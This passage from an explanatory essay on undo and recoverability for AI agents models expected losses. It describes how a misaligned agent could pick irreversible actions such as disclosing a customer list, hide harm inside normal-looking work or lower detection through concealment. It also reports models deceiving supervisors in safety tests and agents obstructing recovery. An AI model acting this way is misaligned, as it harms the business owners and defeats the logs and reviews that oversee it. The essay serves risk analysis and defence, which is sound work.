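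For an overeager or mistaken agent, the share of harmful actions that can be undone, r, depends mainly on the agent's environment. The agent doesn't prefer irreversible actions, so each new backup makes more of its mistakes reversible. A misaligned agent can partly determine r itself by choosing actions that can't be undone. If its goal involves passing a customer list to an outsider, backups won't reverse the disclosure. An attacker who has taken control of a well-meaning agent can also choose irreversible actions.

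The other averages in the formula no longer apply either, because an agent that means to cause harm may choose an action with an unusually high H and a low chance of discovery. Suppose the worst thing a company's agent could do would cost $2 million, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing it deliberately within a year. The expected loss is $2,000, and checkpoints don't reduce it. Restricting the agent's access so that it could do at most $200,000 of damage would cut the expected loss to $200. Using an agent ten times less likely to attempt it would have the same effect.

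Nobody knows what probability to use. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, although it evaluates every model for this. But in safety tests published in 2025 and 2026, some models concealed what they had done or deceived the people supervising them. Many of those tests used situations designed to encourage such behavior, so they are better evidence of what a model can do under pressure than of how often it would do so in a shop.

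An agent can also obstruct recovery without meaning to, as the agents at Replit and PocketOS did. Separate logs and backups protect the owner against both confused and deceitful agents.

Those precautions work less well against harm that looks like normal work. A log can be accurate and still not show that a thousand approved actions together damage the business. If concealment reduced the detection rate in the example to 50 percent, the loss would be about $253,000, mostly from actions the business could have reversed if it had detected them.

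Recoverability still makes a misaligned agent less dangerous. It leaves fewer ways to cause lasting harm and gives people more time to examine the remaining irreversible actions, so an agent that tried to do permanent damage would more often have to do it under review. Reviewers also have to check the data that goes into an irreversible action, because calls that look harmless on their own can be risky in combination.

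### How undo can make agents more reliable

Easy undo can also help developers improve the agent. Fox expected undo to let the people running a system try new solutions without fear of permanent damage, and to let trainees learn from their own mistakes. Developers can have an agent attempt a task many times in a copy of the system, resetting the copy after each attempt, and use the results to train the agent or improve its instructions.

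Reinforcement learning theory supports the same conclusion. In the analysis by Auer and colleagues, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given level of performance grows with the square of the diameter, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the diameter by making the return from the worst state twice as fast therefore cuts the guaranteed learning time to about a quarter.

In the earlier example, the business catches and undoes about 98 mistakes. If it used those mistakes to improve the agent's instructions and halved the error rate, the agent's next 10,000 actions would cost about $5,500 instead of $10,900. The irreversible part of that cost would fall from $4,000 to $2,000, a reduction that more checkpoints could not achieve.

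But the agent can learn only from mistakes that somebody notices. If the shop corrects every wrong price but never discovers the missing postage refunds, its agent may become very good at prices and keep overcharging members for postage. Occasionally checking a random sample of work that seemed successful would give the shop feedback on both kinds of mistake.

An agent trained in copies may also learn the wrong habits. If a reset removes the consequences of every mistake, the agent has little reason to learn that sending an email differs from saving a draft. Developers can correct this by heavily penalising simulated mistakes that would be irreversible in the real world. Plaut and colleagues argue that general agents will inevitably meet new situations in the real world, so training in controlled settings won't be enough, and the agents will also need to recognise unfamiliar situations and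 ask for help.

Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of making assumptions. In use, Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.
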